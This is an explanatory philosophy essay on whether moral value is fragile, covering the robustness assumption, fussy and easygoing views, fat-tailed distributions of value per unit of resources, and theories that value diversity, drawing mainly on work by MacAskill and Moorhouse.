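# Value fragility in moral theories: how small differences can make large differences to moral value

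## What it means for value to be fragile

Some moral theories, but not all, imply that value is fragile, meaning that a small change in the details of an outcome can make a great difference to how good it is. Value fragility is a topic in axiology, the part of moral philosophy that asks which outcomes are better than which. Axiology is only part of ethics, since someone can think one outcome better than another and still think it wrong to bring the better one about, perhaps because doing so would gamble with other people's lives.

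In each of two possible futures, a hundred billion people live long, peaceful lives, with more wealth than they can use and the freedom to do almost as they please. The two societies have the same science and the same laws, except that the second bans a certain kind of experience as unnatural, much as most countries today ban most recreational drugs. At first, these futures seem about equally good, because even if the ban is a mistake, one mistaken law seems unlikely to ruin a civilisation.

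That thought rests on a general principle called the robustness assumption, which is that outcomes that differ only slightly in description differ only slightly in value. The descriptions have to be non-evaluative. They may include who lives, what those people feel and what they do, but not how good any of it is. Otherwise, a large difference in value would already be a large difference in description, and the principle would be empty. Denying the assumption means holding that at least one pair of outcomes differs slightly in description but vastly in value. Philosophers, including Pummer (2017) in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, call this feature hypersensitivity.

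In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) include the ban in a long list of errors that could deprive a rich and liberal society of most of the value within its reach. Whether it would do so depends on the axiology. The society loses little if the forbidden experience is one good among many of similar worth, but if it is far better than anything the citizens do instead, they lose, perhaps without ever noticing, nearly all the value they could have had.

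A single pair of outcomes is enough to refute the robustness assumption, so denying it is a weak claim. A theory might be fragile only at some odd boundary that no real choice will ever approach. It matters more where the sensitive pairs lie and how often anyone would have to choose between them.

A small cause with large effects does not by itself make value fragile. One vote in a close election can decide whether a country goes to war, but an outcome here means a whole history, and a history with the war differs from one without it in a great many respects.

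### A scale built from gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill give words like "vastly" a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has a value of 0. A best feasible future has a value of 1. They define this as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance of anything better.

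MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, assigns every other future a value by comparing it with a gamble. If having future F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction, then v(F) = p. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future that is only as good as a 3 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is worth 0.03, even if it would be pleasant to live in.

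The rule works only if the relation "better than" obeys certain conditions, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Of any two prospects, either one is better or the two are equally good.
- Betterness is transitive, so a prospect that is better than a second one is also better than anything the second one is better than.
- Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
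- For any future ranked between extinction and the best, some probability p makes the bet exactly as good as the future.

Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions. As MacAskill concedes, someone may hold that certain futures can't be compared, or may reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether. Views that place one good above any amount of another tend to violate the last condition, because no amount of the lower good makes up for even a slight risk of losing the higher one. The scale is at best a rough guide for these views.

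It is also not obvious whose probabilities should fix the 99.99th percentile. If they were the reader's own, the reader could never be wrong about how good the best feasible future is. And if the benchmark shifted with events, anything that improved every possible future would raise the benchmark too. MacAskill uses the probabilities of an observer who is far better informed than anyone alive but still cannot predict chaotic processes. Nobody has those probabilities, so particular values on the scale are illustrative rather than measured.

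A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a eutopia, or near-best future, is worth more than 0.9. Neither threshold marks a change in kind, because the scale is built so that going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as valuable as going from 0.45 to 0.55, which crosses the first threshold.

The standard test case is a society that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. At any one time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Most people would probably imagine something similar if asked to describe an ideal society.

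Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose, an outlook the essay calls easygoing liberalism, will consider common-sense utopia at least mostly great. Anyone who instead puts it below 0.5 has to think that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many wonderful-seeming futures do fall below 0.5, though they admit that this is not intuitively obvious. On their view, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of such a future, because eutopia is worth at least 0.9 and the gamble is therefore worth at least 0.54. They do not claim that anyone ought to take the gamble, since it could be the better prospect and still be very wrong to impose on other people.

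A moral view is fussy if it counts few likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. Moorhouse and MacAskill define this more exactly using a reasonable probability distribution over futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome as such. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that distribution (they suggest less than 1 per cent). The condition about effort separates a view's fussiness from people's ability to steer towards a great future. Their essay compares a great future to an uninhabited island that a ship may or may not reach, where fussiness concerns the size of the island rather than the crew's skill at navigating.

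In MacAskill's sense, one view is strictly more easygoing than another if every future that is near-best on the second view is also near-best on the first, and some further futures are near-best on the first view alone. For many pairs of views, neither is strictly more easygoing than the other. For example, on one view the best futures might leave the stars untouched as a nature reserve, while on another they settle every galaxy. No future is near-best on both views, so neither is strictly more easygoing, even if one is much fussier by the percentage measure.

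### Four claims under one name

Writers use "fragile" for at least four different claims, and an argument for one of them can easily pass for an argument for another.

The claim that contradicts the robustness assumption is that a small change in an outcome can make a large difference to its value. It compares two outcomes under the same moral view and does not involve probabilities.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the claim that the target is narrow, meaning that only a small range of futures comes near the best and the rest, including some that look magnificent, fall well short. How narrow the target is depends partly on axiology and partly on which futures are likely.

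In writing on artificial intelligence, "fragility" usually refers to the fragility of values under optimisation. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile". Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, construes it as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The worry is that a future optimised for nearly the right values would be nearly worthless. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, a post that set off a long forum debate, doubts that any distance from what is truly good means losing everything. The small difference in this dispute is between two sets of values, and the futures they lead to may have almost nothing in common. The fragility claim could therefore be true even if the robustness assumption held without exception.

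The remaining claim is that a few ways of using matter, energy and time produce far more value per unit than all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this likely, and it is one of their reasons for expecting a narrow target. But uses can differ greatly in value without value changing sharply from one use to the next. Suppose there were 1,001 ways of using a star's energy, each 1 per cent less valuable than the one before. No two neighbours would differ by much, but the last would be worth only about 1/23,000 as much as the first (0.99^1,000).

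A view can also have a narrow target without sharp changes in value. Suppose that value is proportional to the number of galaxies that a civilisation fills with an ideal society, and that everything else is worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. If the best feasible future fills them all, each ideal galaxy adds one 20-billionth of that future's value, and a mostly-great future needs more than 10 billion of them. Now suppose, for illustration, that only one likely future in two hundred gets that far. The view is then fussy, since just half a per cent of likely futures are mostly great. Yet value never changes sharply, because adding one ideal galaxy to a civilisation that has 2 billion raises its value only from 0.1 to 0.10000000005 of the best feasible future's.

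One could fairly object that a galaxy full of flourishing lives is an immense difference in value in absolute terms. It looks small because the scale measures everything against the best feasible future, which on this view is enormous. "A great difference in value" is therefore a relative notion too. The example survives the objection because a galaxy of flourishing lives is also a large difference in description. On this view, a future with 1 per cent more ideal galaxies is 1 per cent better, whatever its size.

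The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose a view gives any peaceful future the full value of 1 if at least a trillion people ever live in it, and 0.1 if fewer do. At that threshold, one person changes the value by 0.9. But if nineteen out of twenty likely futures are peaceful and have well over a trillion people, then those futures are mostly great, the view is very easygoing, and someone guided by it would seldom need to think about the threshold.

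### What counts as a small difference

How close two outcomes are depends on how we measure the difference between them. The society that bans one kind of experience differs in a single detail from one that allows it only if we count laws. If each of its hundred billion citizens would otherwise have spent an hour a day on the banned experience, the two societies differ in how people spend about 36 trillion hours a year.

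Whether a difference between values is small also depends on how it is measured. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an extreme case, in which someone puts a minus sign in front of an accurate specification of what is good, and strong optimisation for the result produces the worst possible outcome. The change is about as small as possible when counted in bits, but large when the values are drawn as a graph, because the reversed values are the mirror image of the originals. Grace notices something similar about the usual illustrations of fragility, in which someone writes down what matters but forgets to mention consciousness or boredom. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils, where the omission is only a few words but the result is far from a face. She expects that values learned from many examples would go wrong in less drastic ways.

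In the debate that followed her post, one participant argued more generally that "distance" has no meaning fixed in advance. Two things that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in another system of representation, such as the one a machine learns. The participant therefore proposed asking under which distance metrics human values are fragile, rather than whether they are fragile. (A metric is a rule that gives every pair of things a distance, which is zero only between a thing and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never made shorter by a detour.) Which metric is relevant depends on what shapes the future. If economic competition is the main influence, for instance, outcomes with similar profits may count as close, however much they differ in other ways. A second participant wondered whether this brings back the causal story, since somebody still has to say how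 the changes come about. The reply was that once the set of possible changes is known, whether value survives them is a separate question. That seems right, and it means the axiological question can be considered apart from the causal one.

With a metric d in hand, the robustness assumption becomes an inequality:

|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two outcomes and K is some modest constant. A careless choice of d can settle in advance whether a theory is robust. If d(x, y) is defined as the difference in value between x and y, every theory is trivially robust with K = 1. If d puts every pair of distinct outcomes at the same distance, no two distinct outcomes are close, and the assumption never applies. A useful metric must be justified independently of the verdicts it will be used to test.

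Value can also be robust in one direction and fragile in another. The participant who proposed the question about metrics illustrated this with a toy model, warning that it had many problems. In the model, value near a best outcome falls roughly with the square of the distance from it, but faster in some directions than in others. With made-up numbers, let x and y be departures from the ideal in two respects, and let v = 1 − x² − 10,000y². A departure of 0.01 in x lowers v by 0.0001. The same departure in y lowers v by 1, which is the whole difference between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone who had only seen x vary would conclude from excellent evidence that value is robust, and would miss its fragility in y.

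The choice of metric bears on a case that Moorhouse and MacAskill use against one family of views. On these views, value has a fairly low upper limit, which applies after the bad things in the world are subtracted from the good. Suppose that goods and bads weigh equally and that common-sense utopia alone comes close to the limit. Then a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad things cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes the whole future mostly great. They find this strange, because a tiny change in the balance of goods and bads should not take a future from the level of extinction to eutopia. The change is tiny as a share of everything that exists in that future, but it adds a hundred billion happy people at any one time. A defender of the view can say that the number of lives is the measure that counts, and that by this measure the change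 is large. This reply does not make the view attractive, since two million galaxies that add up to nothing remain hard to accept, but it does shift the argument to the choice of metric. The essay also judges views of this family the most likely to be easygoing, meaning that a wide range of futures counts as mostly great, even though value changes sharply in this case.

Value can change sharply through either a jump or a steep slope. Let s be the share of a future's resources that goes into something terrible. On one view, value is 1 when s is zero and jumps down to 0.2 when s is any greater. On another, value falls in a straight line from 1 at s = 0 to 0.2 at s = one billionth, and stays there. Measuring s in billionths makes this slope look ordinary, but no change of units will smooth out the jump. For a society that can control s only to the nearest thousandth, the two views are practically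 the same, since value will almost certainly end up at 0.2 on both. The difference matters for a society with nearly perfect control. Cutting s from half a billionth to a quarter of a billionth raises value by 0.2 on the sloping view, but on the jump view value doesn't rise until s reaches zero.

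## Views on which a few uses of resources are worth far more than the rest

Classical utilitarians want the universe to contain as much pleasure, minus suffering, as possible. Because matter and energy are limited, the total depends on how much pleasure, minus suffering, each arrangement of matter yields. The best arrangement might include nothing that people now love.

"Power Laws of Value", a post by tylermjohn, builds a general hypothesis on this thought. It appeared on 17 March 2025 as part of *Existential Choices Debate Week* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The hypothesis, called Moral Power Laws, is that moral value follows a power law across all the states of the world that humans like for their own sake and want to promote or preserve. States that humans want more get more weight.

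Under a power law, the share of things larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. With α = 1, if a thousand states are worth at least 1 unit each, about a hundred of them are worth at least 10, ten at least 100 and one at least 1,000. If what exists depends on ordinary human wants, most of it will be of the common, nearly worthless kind. According to the post, the future might then have as little as 10^(−20) of the value it could have had.

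A power law cannot hold for arbitrarily high values, because finite resources can be arranged in only finitely many ways, and one of these must be the best. How much the hypothesis matters therefore depends on how much better the best arrangement is than ordinary uses.

### Neurons, computers and hedonium

The post starts with the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which would be enough for 430 rats or, according to the post, 86 billion nematodes. (The nematode count should be nearer 285 million, since the best-studied species has 302 neurons.) It isn't obvious which population has the most value, but it would be surprising if all three had about the same. With a thousand times as many neurons, it would also be surprising if the best thing to build were exactly a thousand human brains rather than one giant mind or a huge number of tiny ones, because natural selection favoured brains for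 leaving descendants, not for producing the most pleasure per neuron.

The really large gains in efficiency come from computers. According to the post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that computers at the physical limit would use matter about 10^20 times as efficiently as brains do, whatever they compute. Removing every computation that doesn't contribute to pleasure should increase efficiency by at least a few more factors of ten. The result is hedonium, the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per unit of resources. MacAskill traces the word to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman.

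Bostrom's figure measures computation, and treating it as a measure of lost value requires two further assumptions. The first is that pleasure depends only on computation, so that a computer running the right program feels what a brain would feel. The second is that people in an ordinary future won't use efficient computers themselves. If they do, they gain the same factor of 10^20, and it cancels out of any comparison between their future and the best one. tylermjohn seems to accept this in a later reply, predicting that computers will make up about 75 per cent of everything anyway because they are so useful. Converting the remaining quarter would make the world only a third better. tylermjohn worries more that the computers might run unconscious software that does science or accumulates power for its owners. So the gap between brains and computers supports Moral Power Laws less than its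 size suggests, and the case depends mostly on differences between programs.

The futurist Anders Sandberg, whose comments tylermjohn quotes, thinks the hypothesis may well be true but doubts that missing the maximum is a disaster, because a civilisation that keeps discovering new values will keep finding greater ones. He estimates that if it samples values from a power law at a constant rate, the best one found so far will grow roughly linearly over time. That is right for α = 1, but in general the best of n samples grows as n^(1/α). With α = 2, a civilisation has to examine a hundred times as many values to find one ten times better.

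### From separability to a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion without assuming hedonism. They argue from linear views, on which the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Forethought's summary of the essay gives hedonistic total utilitarianism as an example of a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill find views on which value grows faster than resources very implausible, partly because such views imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting for a chance of settling space slightly sooner.

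On a linear view, value is separable. If we divide the universe into large enough parcels, each parcel adds its own value to the total, whatever the others contain. This applies only to value in itself. The usefulness of a factory plainly depends on how many other factories there are, and a larger civilisation may gain from specialisation and trade, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that these effects level off at very large scales. The total is then

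V = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + r₃e₃ + …

where r is the quantity of resources in a parcel and e is the value that the parcel yields per unit. Because no parcel affects the worth of another, variety has no value of its own. Whichever arrangement has the highest e, the best policy is to repeat it everywhere. It might be as large as a planet with a history lasting whole epochs, or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

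Suppose that the best feasible future puts all reachable resources to their most valuable use. The value of any other future, as a fraction of the best, is then s × q, where s is the share of resources it uses and q is its average value per unit of resources, as a fraction of the best use's. A future is mostly great only if s × q exceeds 0.5. Both s and q must therefore be above 0.5, but this isn't sufficient, since a civilisation that uses 70 per cent of the resources at 70 per cent of the best efficiency scores 0.49.

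The simplest way for a future to fall far short of the best feasible value is to use few resources. An ideal society confined to the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of that value, unless someone else uses the other galaxies extremely well. This fraction depends on the chance of settling other galaxies as well as on the axiology, because the benchmark is a 99.99th-percentile future. If that chance were below one in ten thousand, the benchmark future might also be confined to the Milky Way, and the same society would achieve nearly all of its value.

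Separability also explains how a linear view can make value fragile. Two civilisations might fill the same galaxies with the same computers but run programs that differ in a few lines of code. If the second program needs twice as much computation to produce the same pleasure, the second civilisation is worth half as much as the first. Because those few lines run on every computer, a tiny difference between the programs becomes an enormous difference in what the computers do in total.

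### How much spread the argument needs

Even a civilisation that uses every galaxy will fall short if it uses them inefficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this very likely, because they expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. One of their reasons is that the value of an arrangement of resources may be the product of how well it does in many respects. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve.

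Suppose that the value produced by different uses of resources is lognormally distributed, with σ the standard deviation of its logarithm, and that each future puts all its resources into a single use drawn at random from this distribution. The 99.99th percentile of a normal distribution lies 3.719 standard deviations above the median, so the use at that percentile yields e^(3.719σ) times as much value as the median use, a ratio that grows exponentially with σ.

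| σ | 99.99th-percentile use, as a multiple of the median | Share of uses worth more than half the 99.99th-percentile use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 41 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.024% |

The median use is mostly great only if e^(3.719σ) is below 2, so σ must be below about 0.19. About two thirds of all uses would then have to have values within about 20% of the median. It is hard to believe that the things a civilisation might do with a star are so close in value.

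Even when σ = 0.5, slightly under 1 per cent of uses are mostly great, which is few enough to make a view fussy. That spread is small, since two thirds of uses lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. Mostly great uses can therefore be rare without any extreme tail, partly because only one use in ten thousand can match the benchmark. But the size of the loss depends heavily on σ. The typical future has about a sixth of the value of the best when σ = 0.5, and about 1/70,000 when σ = 3.

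Few civilisations would put all their resources into one use. A civilisation that spread its resources evenly over a great many random uses would get the mean of the distribution, which for σ = 3 is about 90 times the median. Half of that value would come from the best 0.13 per cent of its uses. The civilisation would still be worth only about 1/780 as much as one that put everything into the 99.99th-percentile use.

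Nobody knows σ, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this uncertainty helps their case. If you are unsure whether a distribution is fat-tailed, they point out, your expected distribution is fat-tailed. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as a notable example. Far from the middle, the thin-tailed possibility contributes almost nothing to the average, so any probability given to the fat-tailed one determines the shape there. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that σ is 0.5 but gives a 1 per cent probability to 3, with the same median either way. In the averaged distribution, the 99.99th-percentile use is worth about 1,070 times the median, compared with 6.4 times if σ were certain to be 0.5.

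This proves less than it seems to. The same person is still 99 per cent sure that a typical use is about a sixth as good as the benchmark, and the well-informed observer whose probabilities fix the benchmark would presumably know which σ is right. The uncertainty does increase the expected gain from finding the best use, since nearly all of that gain comes from the 1 per cent chance that the tail is fat. But this increase depends on giving the median use the same value on both hypotheses. If we instead give the best use the same value on both, the median use has an expected value of about 0.15 of the best, almost the same as if the fat tail had been ruled out.

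### Evidence from the best moments of human lives

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat tails. But in these cases success leads to more success, because the rich invest their wealth and researchers read the papers that others cite. An arrangement of matter doesn't become more valuable because it is already valuable. Their comparison with global health programmes is closer, since it concerns value per unit of cost, but much of that variation comes from how cheaply a programme delivers a benefit rather than how good the benefit is.

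More direct evidence comes from people's reports of intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, this would make five seconds of the bliss more than 60 million times as good, per second, as the life he would have lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the remarks are probably hyperbole and doubt that either man would have made the trade. Even if someone would sincerely make it, the reason could be either that the bliss was immense or that the ten years were hardly worth having.

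In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In a pilot survey, they asked 97 adults aged 21 to 64 to compare the most intense pleasure and pain they could remember with the second most intense. Over half rated the top experience at least twice as intense as the next. If each step doubles the intensity, seven steps are enough for a hundredfold range, and a life plausibly contains that many.

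Part of the reasoning behind the test is mistaken. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect the ratio of the largest to the second-largest experience to be much greater on a scale with a million steps than on one with ten, whatever the distribution. But if ten experiences are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the average ratio is about 1.1 on either scale, so the ratio is evidence of the shape of the distribution's tail rather than the length of the scale.

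If we take the answers literally, they are striking evidence about the shape of the distribution of intensity. Under a power law, the chance that the top experience is more than t times as intense as the second is t^(−α), however many experiences there are, so a typical ratio of 2 implies α = 1. If intensity is lognormally distributed and people are comparing the top two of a hundred experiences, the same ratio implies a σ of about 2.6, close to the extreme case in the table. But it is doubtful that people can put reliable numbers on remembered feelings. "Twice as intense" may mean little more than "clearly more intense", and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy themselves describe the support as tentative.

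*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper from MacAskill's research group, weighs the same evidence against findings that sensations of light, sound and weight roughly follow Weber–Fechner laws, on which sensation grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus. If pleasure behaves similarly, large increases in its causes produce modest increases in feeling. Both patterns could hold if pleasure grows slowly within each kind of experience but the kinds differ enormously. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, though either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

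The paper also describes a choice between a guarantee and a gamble. The guarantee is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. The gamble gives you a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with no net wellbeing. Most people would presumably want the guarantee, or at least hesitate, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times as good as their own best. But they may be unable to imagine it. There was also no evolutionary pressure to make human joy as intense as joy can be. A predator can, within minutes, destroy an animal's prospects of reproducing, and almost nothing can improve them as much in so short a time. This is why terrible pain comes more easily to humans than rapture. Other kinds of minds might not have this imbalance.

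All this evidence assumes that value lies in experience. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, there is no agreed way to decide whether a being that wants its life a thousand times more strongly than a human does gets a thousand times the benefit. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is equally unclear how to compare the deepest possible appreciation with ordinary enjoyment of a sunset.

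*Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about a claim called the extremity of the best. The claim is that, among likely uses of resources with positive value, those more than 10 per cent below the 99.9th percentile in efficiency are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as those within 10 per cent of the maximum. For a lognormal distribution cut off at its 99.99th percentile, the claim is true if σ = 3, where the ratio is about 1/1,400, but false if σ = 2, where it is about 1/260. So knowing that a distribution is fat-tailed isn't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

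However, someone can be unsure whether the gap in value is a thousandfold and still be confident that the target is narrow. The target is narrow as long as likely uses of resources have less than half the value of the best feasible use, and the gamble about ten years of bliss does not rule out a gap of several hundred times.

### Where the argument could fail

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. That is surely true, but it is little evidence about the value of likely uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this point with a comparison to car manufacturing. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars all the time because it is trying to. Future people will also be trying to get things, and some of those things, such as happiness, may be close to what matters. Even if people make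 no extra effort to do what is best as such, the ordinary wish to be happy could make likely uses far more valuable than most possible ones.

What is useful might also happen to be what is good. "Moral Power Laws" considers a theory of mind on which the most efficient computers are also the happiest, but treats this as a fluke that nobody should count on. The match would not have to be exact, since likely uses of resources would only have to be half as efficient at producing value as the best use. But a civilisation that builds computers for work has no obvious reason to make them even half as happy as they could be.

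The best uses might instead form a plateau, with many of them close in value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that several arrangements tie exactly for first place, but near-ties could also undermine their conclusion. If a thousand very different ways of living all came within a factor of two of the best, and people were drawn to them, the target would be broad. Someone who thinks that morality depends on what people value has a particular reason to expect a plateau. The post's author grants that human values, which developed on Earth, may not distinguish between hedonium and things much like it. If careful reflection left people indifferent between most ways of using a star, there would be no narrow peak. The author finds this hard to judge, having come to believe, after much thought, that insect life as a whole has more intrinsic value than the human species.

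On some linear views, extra resources might have diminishing returns in practice. MacAskill considers a utilitarian who wants the best possible chance of creating infinite value, or who hopes to bargain with distant civilisations or with whoever might be simulating our universe. They would try the most promising routes and partners first, so each further galaxy would be worth less than the last. A civilisation would therefore need fewer resources to do well by such a view, but it would still have to aim precisely at a very unusual goal.

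The most direct way to resist the argument is to reject linear views. They imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that there are about 10^22 accessible star systems. If the best feasible future uses them all and is worth 1, common-sense utopia is worth at most about 10^(−22), even if it uses its one star perfectly, while the gamble is worth at least 0.000009. A rule against taking such gambles would not change this ranking, which Moorhouse and MacAskill concede seems wrong. An upper limit on value would avoid it. Separability also fails if variety matters, as in the post's example of a thousand identical spheres, because each further copy of the best arrangement may then add less than the one before.

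## Views that value diversity

The example of the thousand spheres comes from the forum post that proposed Moral Power Laws. According to the post, if diversity is good in itself, a thousand identical spheres might be worth only a thousandth as much as the same spheres with one electron varied in each. A one-gram sphere has about 3 × 10^23 electrons, so nobody could see the change that would make the collection a thousand times better.

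The simplest view with this result sets the value of a collection equal to the number of distinct types in it. The identical spheres score 1 and the altered ones 1,000. Few people think spheres matter in themselves, but the same rule could apply to lives worth living, with each new type of life adding 1 and each exact copy adding nothing.

The value of a collection then depends on how different two things must be to count as different types. Suppose a thousand spheres range in radius from 1 to 2 centimetres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre larger than the one before. They make up a thousand types if a hundredth of a millimetre is enough for a new type, ten if it takes a whole millimetre, and one if size is irrelevant. If value is proportional to the number of types, the value of the same spheres varies by a factor of a thousand across these standards.

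The threshold is hard to place well. If we sort the spheres into bins a millimetre wide, two neighbours on either side of a boundary count as different types, while two spheres at opposite ends of a bin count as the same type, even though they differ about a hundred times as much. We could instead say that spheres share a type whenever their radii differ by less than a millimetre. But then each sphere shares a type with the next, so all of them, from the smallest to the largest, belong to a single type.

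If the view distinguishes types as finely as possible, it can't capture what people care about when they value diversity. No two people or animals are identical down to the last electron, so each would be its own type and the view would just count individuals. Only perfect copies would lose value, and those would most likely be digital minds. If a civilisation ran a million copies of one such mind, it could make them a million times as valuable by storing a different serial number in each.

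In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) raises the related objection that counting types treats them all as equally different, so two species of ant add as much diversity as an ant species and a primate species. Livermore thinks only diversity of experience is valuable in itself, and the experiences of an ant and a primate presumably differ far more than those of two ants.

### The monoculture problem

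Many people do seem to value diversity, but counting types is a bad theory of it. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. Hardly any two of these lives are alike, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

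MacAskill thinks that Variety is better. Most theories of population ethics can't agree, because they accept two principles:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

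Suppose three people have very different lives and welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising the first two to 10 while leaving their lives as different as before is an improvement. The new world has the same welfare levels as a world with three exact copies of the third person, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The world with three copies is therefore better than the original world. The same steps lead from Variety to Homogeneity.

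This result doesn't depend on a linear view. Homogeneity has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality, so utilitarians of several kinds and egalitarians must all prefer it. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Given fixed resources and the ability to copy digital minds perfectly, almost every standard theory recommends making as many copies as possible of whichever life yields the most welfare per unit of resources.

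Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up at least one of the principles. In the three-person case, the obvious one to give up is Anonymity, since it takes account only of how well each life goes. But they can't fully keep Pareto either. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill discusses an objection from Elliott Thornley, who points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety means making some particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better.

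Livermore accepts this drawback in his own view, which implies that making one person slightly better off can make the world worse if it also makes that person's life more like everyone else's. He and MacAskill both still accept the weaker principle that raising someone's welfare is an improvement as long as diversity stays the same. MacAskill compares the case to valuing nature for its own sake, which also implies that a change can be better for every person and worse overall. The comparison should reassure people who already believe that some things are good without benefiting anyone, but it gives other people no reason to believe this.

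### Reasons to value variety

In his first argument, MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that anyone would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so a civilisation fills the universe with repetitions of the better one, and the first moment never happens. To MacAskill this feels like a tremendous loss. He connects this feeling with an idea in Plato and Leibniz that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile thing rather than only the best kind. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, quote Thomas Aquinas's similar view that an angel is better than a stone but two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone.

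Variety also seems to matter within a single life. Given an extraordinarily long life, most people would presumably choose many different wonderful experiences over one perfect experience repeated forever, even if guaranteed never to get bored. MacAskill extends this to whole worlds using an impartial observer, a device he traces to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare. The observer judges a world by asking how good it would be to live every life in it, one after another. In Homogeneity, the observer would live the same life again and again.

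This seems to be the best of the arguments, but it works only if the boundaries between people don't matter much. MacAskill has suggested, more poetically, that morally we may all be living one life. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects to this idea, arguing that if your wellbeing counts for less because others have already enjoyed wellbeing of the same type, then it is no longer good for your sake, but only for its contribution to a diverse collection of pleasures. In Homogeneity, each person lives an excellent life once and doesn't have to repeat anything.

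Another argument compares experiences to art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. If copies of statues and repeated feats have diminishing value, copies of experiences might too. However, the first journey was also more dangerous and uncertain, so the example doesn't isolate the value of being first.

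MacAskill's remaining reason is theoretical: if near-copies add less and less value, we can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. Parfit's drab world, where people listen to muzak and eat potatoes, is also very uniform, and MacAskill doubts that this is a coincidence. Livermore notes that the philosopher David Heyd describes such a world as "swarming" with people, a word that suggests insects. Livermore proposes imagining a large population whose lives are barely worth living but as varied as those of a small, flourishing one, and thinks it isn't obvious that preferring the large population would be repugnant. If he is right, some of the evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion is actually evidence that variety is valuable.

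### Two attempts to explain the preference away

A sceptic can say that variety is good only because it encourages exploration and learning, and that people who have seen these benefits come to prefer variety even where it doesn't bring them. MacAskill replies that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for this. His reply shows how strong his intuition is without explaining where it came from.

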